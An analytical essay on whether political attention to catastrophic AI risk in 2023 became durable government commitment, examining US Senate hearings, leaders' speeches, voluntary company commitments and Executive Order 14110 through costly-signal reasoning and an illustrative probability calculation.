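Downs based his cycle on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested it by counting 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 when the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In almost every policy area, this activity clearly peaked in at least one decade. In the areas where they compared the years before and after a peak, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards. They concluded that activity falls after the peak but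 does not return to its old level.

This supports Downs, but the 66% figure is less reliable than it looks. It comes from five policy areas, including education. By the paper's own count, education was busiest in the 1970s, the last decade in the data, so there was no later period to measure. The five areas exclude housing, which peaked in the 1940s and was no busier on average over the next three decades than it had been in the 1930s.

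Peters and Hogwood compared their counts of government reorganisations with Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, public concern and reorganisation peaked in the same decade. Reorganisation peaked a decade later in four others, and it came first only in social welfare. Institutions can therefore appear after public concern has peaked, so it would have been too early to declare failure at the end of 2023. But data grouped by decade can't show whether three years is long enough to wait.

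Peters and Hogwood also found that after a burst of activity, governments spend much of their effort replacing what they just built. In commerce, replacements rose from 38% of all changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s. A renamed agency could therefore mean that the government was correcting a hasty mistake, developing a policy further, or changing its priorities.

### Guest's "risk awareness moment"

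In *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, written in April 2023, Oliver Guest of the research organisation Rethink Priorities says that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable, after a risk awareness moment. These could be national regulation, agreements between countries or laboratories, or action by one country's security services. The cost that would make a measure extreme was, in his view, mainly hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

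Guest's definition depends on who has become concerned. An agreement between AI laboratories might require convincing only their leaders, while a national law would require convincing people in government and perhaps the public. The definition also doesn't specify what convinced them, which might be an accident or a book, or whether they changed their minds suddenly or gradually.

He gave three reasons why awareness might not produce adequate measures:

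- Governments or companies may be unable to put good measures in place fast enough. Guest thought the time available could be short, because an AI system impressive or harmful enough to alarm everyone might not be far from one that could cause an existential catastrophe.
- People who come to see how dangerous AI could be may also see how beneficial it could be. Someone who hopes that AI will greatly extend their life might accept a higher risk to get it sooner.
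- Countries may fail to cooperate even when each would prefer an agreement. The United States and China might both want limits on training powerful systems, and each might still refuse because it expects the other to cheat.

Guest thought various audiences had moved closer to such a moment over the previous six months or so, but he called his evidence anecdotal. He noted that the pause letter had 1,404 signatures when he wrote, many from people outside academic computer science, while a single machine-learning conference had drawn 30,000 people in 2021. He also didn't know what the academics who signed had believed a year earlier, so their signatures might not have shown that they had changed their minds.

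A risk awareness moment is hard to detect. A government that adopts an extreme measure shows that the measure was possible, but if it does nothing, either the moment has not come or one of Guest's three obstacles may have got in the way. Even an obvious disaster may not settle the matter. *Warning Shots*, another EA Forum post, argues that when people no longer agree on facts or trust experts, others can reframe, dismiss or drown out an event that might once have united a country.

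### Costly signals

Nobody can observe a government's commitment directly, so the best evidence is a costly signal. This is an act that requires giving up money, votes or freedom of action, which a government without real commitment would be unlikely to do.

This idea is well developed in international relations, because governments have to judge whether a rival's threat is a bluff. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their threats and promises believable. They can sink costs, by paying up front for something such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands, by making a threat or promise that their own public will punish them for abandoning. In AI policy, a government that hires scientists and buys computers to test AI models has sunk costs. A prime minister who promises a law by a certain date has tied their hands, but only if voters would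 notice and care when the date passed. That depends on the issue's salience, meaning how much it matters to people compared with other issues. If salience is low, voters are unlikely to punish a leader for breaking even a very firm promise.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more kinds of cost. One of them, the installment cost, resembles a public body's annual budget because the sender has to keep paying. In Quek's experiments, every kind of costly signal could make the sender more believable when the cost was high.

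A signal can be sincere without being a lasting commitment. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying this difference, which earlier scholars had often muddled. A minister who is frightened of AI may spend heavily on reducing the risk and be out of office a year later. Another who cares very little about AI might sign a treaty that binds every later government. The treaty is more likely to last, even though the spending is better evidence of conviction.

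Some government acts are also much harder to complete than others. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) studied decades of government activity in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. It found that in all three countries institutional friction, the resistance a proposal meets from rules and procedures, was greater at later stages of policymaking. A legislature can hold a hearing as soon as an issue comes up, but opponents have many chances to stop a law or a budget before it passes. A completed law is therefore better evidence than a hearing that someone was prepared to devote time and votes to the issue.

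### Four questions to ask of any signal

One test of commitment is how much a person gives up. The heads of the AI laboratories gave up little by signing the extinction statement. Colbourn planned to give up far more by selling a significant part of his assets, but that was evidence about him, not about Parliament. It also matters who makes the sacrifice. A politician who supports a law that is expensive for AI companies may give up nothing, and may even win votes if the companies are unpopular.

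One test of commitment is who can undo it and how easily. A speech creates nothing that a later government would have to undo. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature, while repealing a federal statute takes another act of Congress. A public body can also change without being abolished, if its budget shrinks or its leaders give it different work. Peters and Hogwood mention the Army Corps of Engineers, which greatly changed its approach to the environment while its structure stayed much the same.

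*Does it concern catastrophic risk or AI in general?* A law against faked videos might be politically difficult to pass, hard to repeal and still in force decades later, but we would learn almost nothing from it about whether legislators feared a catastrophe. The distinction is less clear for measures that serve several purposes, like those the White House committee favoured in 2016. Downs also noted that parts of a faded problem can become attached to the issue that replaces it, so rules on catastrophic risk might pass inside a bill that most voters associate with jobs or children. The wording of a measure is therefore better evidence of whether it concerns catastrophic risk than the speeches made for it.

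One test of commitment is whether it persists after the news moves on. Nobody could know this in 2023, which is one reason the strategists' confidence was premature. Even persistence can mislead, since an organisation may survive only because nobody cares enough to challenge it. It would still be durable, but its survival would be poor evidence that politicians remained worried.

### A calculation with invented numbers

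A rough calculation with invented numbers can show how much it matters what a government gives up to send a signal. Suppose 1,000 issues suddenly attract political attention, and governments have a durable commitment to 300 of them. Without other evidence, a given issue has a 30% chance of being one of the 300.

Now suppose that a legislature holds hearings on 90% of the issues with durable commitment and 70% of the rest. That makes 270 issues with hearings in the first group and 490 in the second, so about 36% of the issues with a hearing have durable commitment. The hearing raises the estimate only slightly, from 30%, because legislatures hold hearings on most prominent issues.

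A statute that comes with funding is much rarer. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 issues have durable commitment, and that a funded statute passes for 40% of those (120 issues) but only 5% of the other 700 (35 issues). An issue with a funded statute then has a 120 in 155 chance of having durable commitment, or about 77%.

| Evidence (invented numbers) | Likelihood if commitment is durable | Likelihood if not | Chance of durable commitment, starting from 30% |
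|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing held | 90% | 70% | 36% |
| No hearing | 10% | 30% | 13% |
| Funded statute passed | 40% | 5% | 77% |
| No funded statute | 60% | 95% | 21% |

A legislature that really cared about the risk would almost certainly hold a hearing, so the absence of one would be more informative than its occurrence. Even committed governments often fail to pass a statute, perhaps for the reasons Guest gave, so not having one is weaker evidence of passing attention than it may seem.

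The result for statutes depends more on the assumptions than the result for hearings. If legislatures held hearings on only half of the issues without durable commitment, a hearing would still raise the chance of such commitment to just 44%. If legislatures passed funded statutes for 20% of the issues without durable commitment, perhaps because the sums were trivial, a statute would raise the chance to 46% instead of 77%.

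Several weak signals can add up, but only if they are independent. Five signals, each as weak as the hearing, would raise the chance of lasting commitment from 30% to 60% if each appeared or failed to appear regardless of the others. Suppose instead that all five are reactions to one event. A startling product comes out, newspapers cover it, pollsters ask about it, experts sign a statement, legislators hold a hearing and a head of government gives a speech. If any one of these signals guarantees the other four, all five together raise the chance only to 36%, the same as one signal would. The signals of 2023 were somewhere in between, and probably closer to the second case, since most came within a year of ChatGPT's release and many of the people involved were reacting to one another.

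Even the 60% figure holds only if whoever collected the five signals left out none that failed to appear. Looking only for encouraging examples creates a selection effect that can be very large. If five other independent signals, each as likely as the hearing, had failed to appear, the chance of durable commitment given all ten would be below 1%.

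## What did the Senate hearings show?

In September 2023 Tegmark cited Senate hearings as evidence that the pause letter had worked, and in November Barnett cited a congressional hearing. Two hearings make a good test of their claim because the same subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held both in the same room, ten weeks apart. Hardly anyone mentioned the end of humanity when senators questioned Sam Altman on 16 May, but the chairman raised it in his opening remarks on 25 July.

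Congress had been discussing AI for years before the 2023 hearings. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, said in May that "a year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing" because the public was not yet widely aware of the technology. That was true of chatbots, but according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2021*, the Congress that sat in 2019 and 2020 mentioned AI in its bills and reports more than three times as often as the one before it. It also passed the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021 and set up a White House office to coordinate AI policy. So a hearing in 2023 was not new just because it was about AI, though one about AI catastrophe would have been new.

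### May: "the effect on jobs"

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official transcript of the May hearing, opens with Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, playing a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words, which warned of disinformation, biased algorithms and the exploitation of personal data. Those subjects took up much of the next three hours.

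Blumenthal later read aloud Altman's 2015 line about superhuman machine intelligence threatening the existence of humanity. He then told Altman, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," which he called his own biggest nightmare. Altman didn't correct him and gave an optimistic answer about jobs.

Another witness, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI, told the senators that he did not think Altman's worst fear was employment, and that Altman had never said what it was. Altman replied that he feared the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" and that if the technology went wrong, it could go quite wrong. He still didn't mention extinction, though he signed the extinction statement two weeks later.

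OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, may have been polite, or he may have judged that talk of human extinction would go down badly in a Senate hearing room. But even under oath and asked about his own earlier sentence on human survival, he gave a vaguer answer than the statement he signed two weeks later. That is weak evidence against the idea that by mid-May anyone could speak openly about such risks anywhere.

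John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, came closest to discussing catastrophic risk. He asked the witnesses what two or three rules they would make, assuming that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that this might not stop them from regulating it badly, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use it, on purpose or by accident, "to kill all of us".

Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable systems, tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself and escaping, and independent audits. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs, a monitoring agency that could recall products, and funding for safety research. Christina Montgomery of IBM, the third witness, wanted companies to disclose more about their models and Congress to regulate particular uses. Kennedy called Marcus's safety review a good suggestion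 but wasn't sure he agreed with it. Kennedy's question led to the most useful few minutes of the hearing for anyone worried about catastrophe, but he posed the danger as a hypothesis, so the question is poor evidence of what he believed.

Near the end of the hearing, Marcus said that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman thought it was appropriate to have spent most of the time on current risks, but asked for time to be made for later ones too. Blumenthal, who had talked to Altman privately, said the greater dangers might be closer than many people realized.

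### Which policies could a senator support?

The Overton window concerns policies, and the May transcript is more impressive on those. Nobody in the room treated licensing AI companies as an eccentric idea. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, wanted an agency that could grant and revoke their licences. When Montgomery said IBM didn't think a new agency was necessary, he told her he couldn't understand how she could say that about perhaps the most transformative technology ever. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had concluded that "we absolutely have to have an agency". Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

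Support for a new AI agency had limits. Hawley thought regulators usually ended up serving the industries they were supposed to watch, and preferred to let people sue AI companies. Blumenthal warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientists.

A pause got much less support. Hawley asked each witness about the six-month moratorium and seemed open to it, wondering whether it would help people develop safety standards. Marcus had signed the pause letter, but said he took it "spiritually, not literally" and agreed that a pause was unrealistic. Altman rejected the idea. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said, "Nobody's pausing," and Blumenthal compared a pause to sticking one's head in the sand while America's adversaries moved ahead.

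The hearing showed fairly clearly that in May 2023 a senator of either party could support licensing the most powerful AI systems, at least in conversation, while the pause letter's central demand remained outside the Overton window. Altman used the phrase himself to make a different point. He told Booker that when OpenAI started, it had been "very outside the Overton Window" to think that AGI was possible at all, and that this had shifted a lot.

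### July: extinction in the opening statement

The transcript of the July hearing, also titled the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), opens in a different tone. Blumenthal said the word he kept hearing from people in Connecticut and around the country was "scary". He said they were gripped by the image of an out-of-control AI copying itself and perhaps creating pandemic viruses. He told the witnesses that their written testimony reinforced those fears, including the fear of "potentially even human extinction", and that he thought their views were objective and based on facts.

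He had also made up his mind about an agency. He now wanted one that would fund research into countermeasures as well as make rules, and he listed what the law might contain:

- licences for companies doing high-risk AI development
- testing and auditing by outside parties or, preferably, the new agency
- legal limits on certain uses of AI in elections and nuclear warfare
- labels on AI-generated material, and access to data for researchers

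Blumenthal's concerns about AI clearly broadened in ten weeks. In May, when he heard the phrase "existence of humanity", he thought of unemployment. In July he asked about an AI that could decide on its own to make a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply, and whether countermeasures were humanly possible. He still worried about unemployment, describing the dangers as "not just extinction but loss of jobs" and calling job loss potentially one of the worst nightmares.

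The choice of witnesses explains much of the change. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had all signed the extinction statement. Amodei focused on one of the risks he listed, the misuse of biology. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months and found that AI could already fill in some of the specialised steps in making a biological weapon, though unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that it would be able to fill in all of them within two or three years.

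Bengio had once thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but now thought it could arrive within a few years or decades. He estimated that the right regulation might make a rogue AI about a hundred times less likely. Because bad actors would ignore the rules, he said, governments should also fund research on defences. Russell wanted companies to have to use an off switch if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. He also wanted compulsory recalls of systems that broke the rules. He argued that a company required to prove its system would never repeat the offence would have a strong reason to find out how the system worked.

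Bengio and Russell had both signed the pause letter, but neither asked the senators for a pause. Blumenthal repeated that he didn't think one would happen.

Because a chairman helps decide who testifies, the July hearing is good evidence about Blumenthal but weaker evidence about the Senate. The hearing and the extinction statement are also not fully independent signs of a shift, because the three people who testified in July had all signed the statement in May.

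One of the five senators present talked about human extinction, while the others mostly kept to their own subjects. Hawley pressed Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, asked how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply of chips, and criticised the pay of Kenyan workers who had screened violent material for ChatGPT. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked about fake election videos and telephone scams. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee described a country singer who had to refresh a Spotify playlist 13 times before it offered her a song by a woman. Jon Ossoff of Georgia attended, but the transcript contains no remarks from him.

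### The hearings as strategists read them

Many AI risk strategists knew the two hearings through quotations that readers had selected and posted on the EA Forum. One commenter on the May selection said the hearing was much more directly about core AI safety than they had expected, and that they were growing more optimistic that serious venues would discuss the subject. The compiler replied that the quoted parts were "much more focused on that than the parts I didn't quote".

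A count of the words spoken in each hearing shows how large the difference was.

| | 16 May | 25 July |
|---|---|---|
| Senators present | 13 | 5 |
| Length | 2 hours 54 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| "Extinction" | 0 | 2 (both Blumenthal) |
| "Jobs" | 26 | 5 |
| "Election" or "elections" | 28 | 16 |
| "China" | 6 (and two china shops) | 8 |

The May selection on the EA Forum left out all 28 mentions of elections, all six mentions of China, and the exchanges about songwriters' royalties, local newspapers, and whether chatbots work well in languages other than English. It included Kennedy's hypothesis and most of what Altman said about AGI. The compiler did nothing dishonest, and even noted that Altman failed to correct Blumenthal about jobs. But someone who read only the selection would have misunderstood what worried 13 senators.

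Word counts can also understate how much a hearing dealt with catastrophic risk. Kennedy imagined everyone dying without using the word "extinction". In July, Bengio and Russell talked four times about "rogue AI", a phrase nobody used in May, and Amodei's warning about biological weapons also concerned catastrophe. The July hearing was much more about catastrophic risk than the May hearing. The person who compiled quotations from it had planned a short post but ended up with something closer to a partial transcript.

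Even so, elections came up eight times as often as extinction in July. In *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI safety laws, commended the senators for discussing existential risk and offered another selection of quotations. It acknowledged that the hearing also covered privacy, misinformation and jobs.

The choice of hearings also created a selection effect. While Altman testified in May, another Senate committee was holding a hearing on the government's own use of AI. A summary published by Stanford Law School called that hearing "arguably more important". The hearing received far less attention than Altman's and offered little evidence that senators feared a catastrophe.

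### Leach's study of six hearings

The subcommittee held six hearings under the title "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach (2026) studied all six to find out which ideas about AI the industry brought to them and whether senators adopted those ideas. The hearings included about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, coded the testimony in passages of one to six lines, and grouped these into themes.

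She found three. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits, such as curing cancer, which senators often repeated without the companies' cautious wording. The second was that nobody can stop AI, and she quotes Blumenthal comparing AI development to a gold rush. The third, which she calls "AI nationalism", was that American companies are building something that embodies American values and must stay ahead of China.

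Leach openly criticizes the industry. She draws on scholars who regard much of the talk about AGI as hype, and she thinks speculation about the future distracts from present harms such as discrimination and environmental damage. An AI risk strategist would disagree with nearly all of that. But Leach also objects that senators dismissed a pause even though experts had asked for one, which was roughly Colbourn's complaint.

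Her evidence that industry dominated the hearings is weaker than her wording suggests. She says the witnesses were "overwhelmingly" industry representatives, ten of sixteen, but her own list has 21 witnesses. By her labels, eight of them worked only for technology companies. She reaches ten by adding Marcus and Bengio, who came to criticise the companies' conduct. Adding three witnesses from the final hearing who had current or former ties to the industry brings the total to 13 of 21, but the subcommittee had invited those three to say what companies kept from the public.

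She also doesn't report how often each theme came up, so we can't tell from her study whether senators talked more about AI's benefits or its dangers. And she goes too far in saying that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI or limit the companies' power. Blumenthal proposed licensing, and Altman agreed that an agency should be able to put a company like his out of business.

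Her themes are still a better guide to what came later than the collections of quotations. In May 2023, when Welch asked about the perils of a new agency, Altman first answered that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress", a remark that hardly anyone counting signs of a shift used.

### Schumer's forums

In the autumn of 2023, parallel to the hearings, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, ran a series of nine AI Insight Forums with two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich. The discussions were private, so there are no transcripts. At the first forum, in September, Schumer asked a room of technology executives, union leaders and civil rights advocates whether government should play a role in regulating AI. He said afterwards that everyone raised their hand.

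The eighth forum, in December, was convened to discuss "risk, alignment, and guarding against doomsday scenarios". *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Chuck Schumer's office, lists Bengio and Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, alongside Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Seven years earlier, the US Chamber of Commerce had told the White House that people who feared rogue AI misunderstood sentience. By 2023, Schumer, the Senate's leader, was asking MIRI for advice. The forum is better evidence of who could get a hearing in Washington than anything in the May transcript.

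The forums led the four senators to publish a "roadmap" in May 2024. In it they called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and left most questions of regulation to the committees. The roadmap mentioned the risks of advanced AI but created no duties for anyone.

### What became law

In July 2023 Amodei told the senators that Congress should aim to have restraints in place by 2025 or 2026, or "we're going to have a really bad time". That September Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a law with an independent oversight body, licences for the most advanced models and compulsory audits. By December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these.

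Congress did pass two narrower measures connected with the July hearing. Blumenthal had mentioned people who adapted an image generator to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. In May 2025, the Take It Down Act, which Klobuchar sponsored with the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, made publishing such pictures a federal crime, but it has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The defence authorisation act of December 2024 came closer by declaring that AI should not compromise the principle that humans carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This does concern mass deaths, but nobody was proposing to give AI that role, so Congress gave up very little by making the declaration.

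The lack of a statute on catastrophic risk is only moderate evidence that the senators didn't mean what they said about it, because other AI bills stalled too. The senators had talked far more about elections, and Blumenthal had said that nothing focuses the attention of Congress better than an election. Klobuchar's committee approved bills on deceptive AI in campaigns in May 2024, but the Senate did not pass them before the vote that November. Hawley and Blumenthal's short bill to deny AI companies the legal shield that protects social media failed in December 2023, when Hawley asked for unanimous consent and Cruz objected. Congress struggles to pass almost anything about technology, as the senators themselves said repeatedly in both hearings.

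### From licensing to a moratorium on state laws

The subcommittee's next hearings covered legislation, journalism and election deepfakes. It returned to advanced AI in September 2024 with a session on "insiders' perspectives". The witnesses included Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, and William Saunders, a former member of its technical staff (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Both told the senators that leading companies were seriously trying to build AGI.

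Republicans won the Senate in November 2024, and Altman returned in May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired. Two years earlier, Altman had asked for a licensing agency. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a news report in which Altman called it "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. Altman now wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Mowshowitz thought this amounted to no regulation, and judged that most of the senators and witnesses wanted the same thing.

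Mowshowitz also warned that the Senate was preparing to override state AI laws without replacing them. Later that month the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal money for broadband. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz had championed the moratorium. After a compromise between him and Blackburn failed, she led the effort to strike it, and he voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. Blackburn wanted to protect children and musicians, and Tennessee already had a law against cloning a singer's voice, the subject she had raised with Altman in 2023. Other senators objected to Washington overruling the states.

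The vote left the states free to pass laws on any AI risk, including catastrophic ones. It is good evidence that senators did not want to be seen leaving AI unregulated, but very little evidence of whether they feared a catastrophe. A coalition for regulating AI existed by 2025, but parents and country singers had done at least as much to build it as people worried about extinction. When Hawley held a hearing on AI chatbots that September, the witnesses included parents whose children had died by suicide.

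### Do hearings pay off later?

A defender of the 2023 hearings could reply that they were never likely to produce a law within three years. Hearings teach senators about a subject and bring together people who can act when an opportunity comes. That preparation matters if Kingdon is right that a policy window can close because no one has worked out a proposal.

Blumenthal and Hawley are the best evidence that attention to catastrophic risk was more than passing, at least in their own case. In May 2023, Blumenthal took a sentence about human survival to be about unemployment. Hawley, a conservative Republican, talked mostly about corporate power. Yet in September 2025, two years after their framework, they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would make developers of the most advanced systems submit them before release to a federal programme, which would test for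 dangers including loss of human control.

However, the expertise belongs to particular people. Blumenthal lost the chairmanship when his party lost the Senate, and their bill had not become law by December 2026, a month after Democrats won back both houses. Companies also learn from hearings. Senators received Altman as warmly when he opposed licensing in 2025 as when he supported it in 2023.

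## What did the words of presidents and prime ministers commit them to?

On 30 March 2023, the day after newspapers reported the pause letter, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI. She answered that there was "a comprehensive process in place". Doocy then quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim in Time that without an indefinite halt "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked if she agreed that this did not sound good. The White House's official transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter from both the reporters and Jean-Pierre. She mentioned the comprehensive process five times and thanked Doocy "for the drama". The next reporter apologised for returning to "a little more serious topic", Russia's recent arrest of the American journalist Evan Gershkovich.

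The LessWrong thread *Widening Overton Window* listed Doocy's question among its signs of a shift, and Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, covered it for The Independent. The exchange shows that a reporter could bring up human extinction at the White House, but also that a spokeswoman could laugh it off without consequence. The only policy she named was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the administration had published the previous October, before ChatGPT came out.

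Seven months later, Britain's prime minister read the extinction statement aloud in a prepared speech. This was a large change in what a politician could say, even allowing for the difference between a British speech and an American press briefing.

### Other people's warnings

Rishi Sunak first responded to the extinction statement by sharing it on Twitter with the words "The government is looking very carefully at this." According to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, he also told broadcasters that people would be concerned by reports of an existential risk and that he wanted them to be reassured. A week later, according to LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023), he was trying to avoid "scaremongering".

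Sunak went further on 26 October. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. He quoted the extinction statement, then immediately said that nobody needed to lose sleep over this now and that some experts thought it would never happen.

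António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had used the statement in much the same way on 12 June. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, and that "we must take those warnings seriously". But the briefing was about online hate and lies, and he went straight on to say that AI "must not distract us" from the damage digital technology was already doing. On 13 September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in full to the European Parliament. Von der Leyen (2023), in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, introduced it as an example of "very real threats" that Europe should not underestimate.

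All three were passing on somebody else's warning, but journalists and forum users tended to leave that out when they repeated the leaders' words. *UN chief warns AI threat on par with nuclear war* (Massoud, 2023) attributed the comparison to Guterres, and the Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) attributed its comparison to Sunak. In May, an EA Forum post reported Sunak's meeting with the heads of three AI companies under the title *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic CEOs* (2023). A commenter pointed out that the quotation marks suggested words Sunak had not used.

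Quoting the warning to a parliament is still evidence that a leader did not find it ridiculous. Guterres also came close to adopting it when he addressed the Security Council's first debate on AI on 18 July. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, he attributed the talk of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks" to AI's creators. But he later referred to long-term global risks and said, without citing anyone, that "AI poses just such a risk."

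President Biden said much less. On 4 May he dropped in on a meeting with the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. SecurityWeek's *Biden, Harris Meet With CEOs About AI Risks* quotes a video he posted, in which he told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". He didn't specify the danger, but the White House (2023) summary of the meeting lists risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. Altman attended the meeting, twelve days before he gave the Senate a vague account of his worst fear. By June, top officials were discussing AI two or three times a week, according to Fortune (2023).

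When Biden announced the companies' voluntary commitments on 21 July, he spoke for six minutes and did not mention extinction or loss of control. He talked about threats to democracy, jobs and values, compared AI with social media, and said that managing the risk would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight" (Biden, 2023, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*).

### What they promised

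| Speaker and occasion, 2023 | On catastrophe | New promise |
|---|---|---|
| Jean-Pierre, press briefing, 30 March | Would not discuss it | None |
| Biden, meeting with AI executives, 4 May | "Enormous danger", unspecified | None |
| Sunak, after the extinction statement | Existential risk, as reported by others | To look at it "very carefully" |
| Guterres, press briefing, 12 June | Existential threat, as declared by experts | Proposals for international agreements |
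| Guterres, Security Council, 18 July | Existential risks, and AI as a long-term global risk | An advisory board |
| Biden, announcing commitments, 21 July | Nothing | More executive action, and work with Congress on a law |
| Von der Leyen, European Parliament, 13 September | Quoted the extinction statement | Supercomputer access for AI start-ups |
| Sunak, Royal Society, 26 October | Loss of control, and quoted the extinction statement | An AI Safety Institute |

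In *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, the Future of Life Institute welcomed von der Leyen's speech as a reflection of "the greater shift" in how people talked about AI safety. Yet the one new measure she announced that day would help start-ups train more AI models. She also called for a global scientific panel on AI, like the one on climate change, and asked Parliament to finish the AI Act quickly. The Commission had proposed that law in April 2021, so the alarm of 2023 did not prompt it, but may have affected its contents. In December 2023, negotiators agreed on a special category for models posing "systemic risk" (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024, *Frontier AI Regulation*).

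Guterres could promise little, because the UN can't regulate companies unless its member states agree. He welcomed calls for a new UN body, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but could only create an advisory board himself, which he launched in October (*António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on launching the Secretary-General's Advisory Body*).

Sunak's promises cost the most. Britain had already put £100 million into an AI safety taskforce, which he said was more than any other country had spent, and the new institute would build on that taskforce. In the same speech he promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer, £2.5 billion for quantum computers and another £100 million for AI in medicine.

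Sunak also promised "not to rush to regulate", arguing that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. That is a fair argument against detailed rules on how to build AI, but a poor one against making companies show their models to the government, since that is how the government would come to understand them. Sunak said that companies should not mark their own homework, but his institute could see their models only with their permission.

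### The promises of seven companies

The companies that Biden hosted in July were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight commitments, and the text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), deals with catastrophe far more directly than Biden did. In the first commitment, the companies agreed to test new models, using their own staff and outsiders, and to give significant attention to whether the models could:

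- make it easier to develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons
- find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems
- use tools and control physical equipment
- make copies of themselves, or "self-replicate"

A fifth item covered societal risks such as bias. The companies also agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased models from theft, and publish reports on what their models could do. The other four commitments were to reward people for finding flaws, label AI-generated images and sound, research bias and privacy, and use AI to fight problems such as cancer and climate change.

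The commitments that mention particular models apply only to those more powerful than GPT-4 and everything else then on the market. The pause letter had asked laboratories to stop training roughly this class of model, and four months later the White House asked them to test it. Meta agreed to the commitments although none of its executives had signed the extinction statement, which suggests that the companies did not find the terms very demanding.

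The document contains no deadlines or penalties, and it doesn't put anyone in charge of checking compliance. The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps have treated a broken promise as deceptive advertising, but only if the breach was clear, and a company can easily claim to have given something "significant attention". The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but they didn't specify whose regulations.

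The commitments had some effects. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to share safety practices, which the second commitment required in some form. Eight more companies made the commitments in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The order Biden signed on 30 October repeated the list of dangers in stricter form.

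### Executive Order 14110

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government. It can't create duties for private companies unless Congress has given the president the power to do so. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for that power, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence.

Biden's order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) introduced a legal category called the "dual-use foundation model". This is a large, general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. For example, such a model might substantially help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade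 human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". A model qualified even if its maker had added safeguards to stop people using those abilities.

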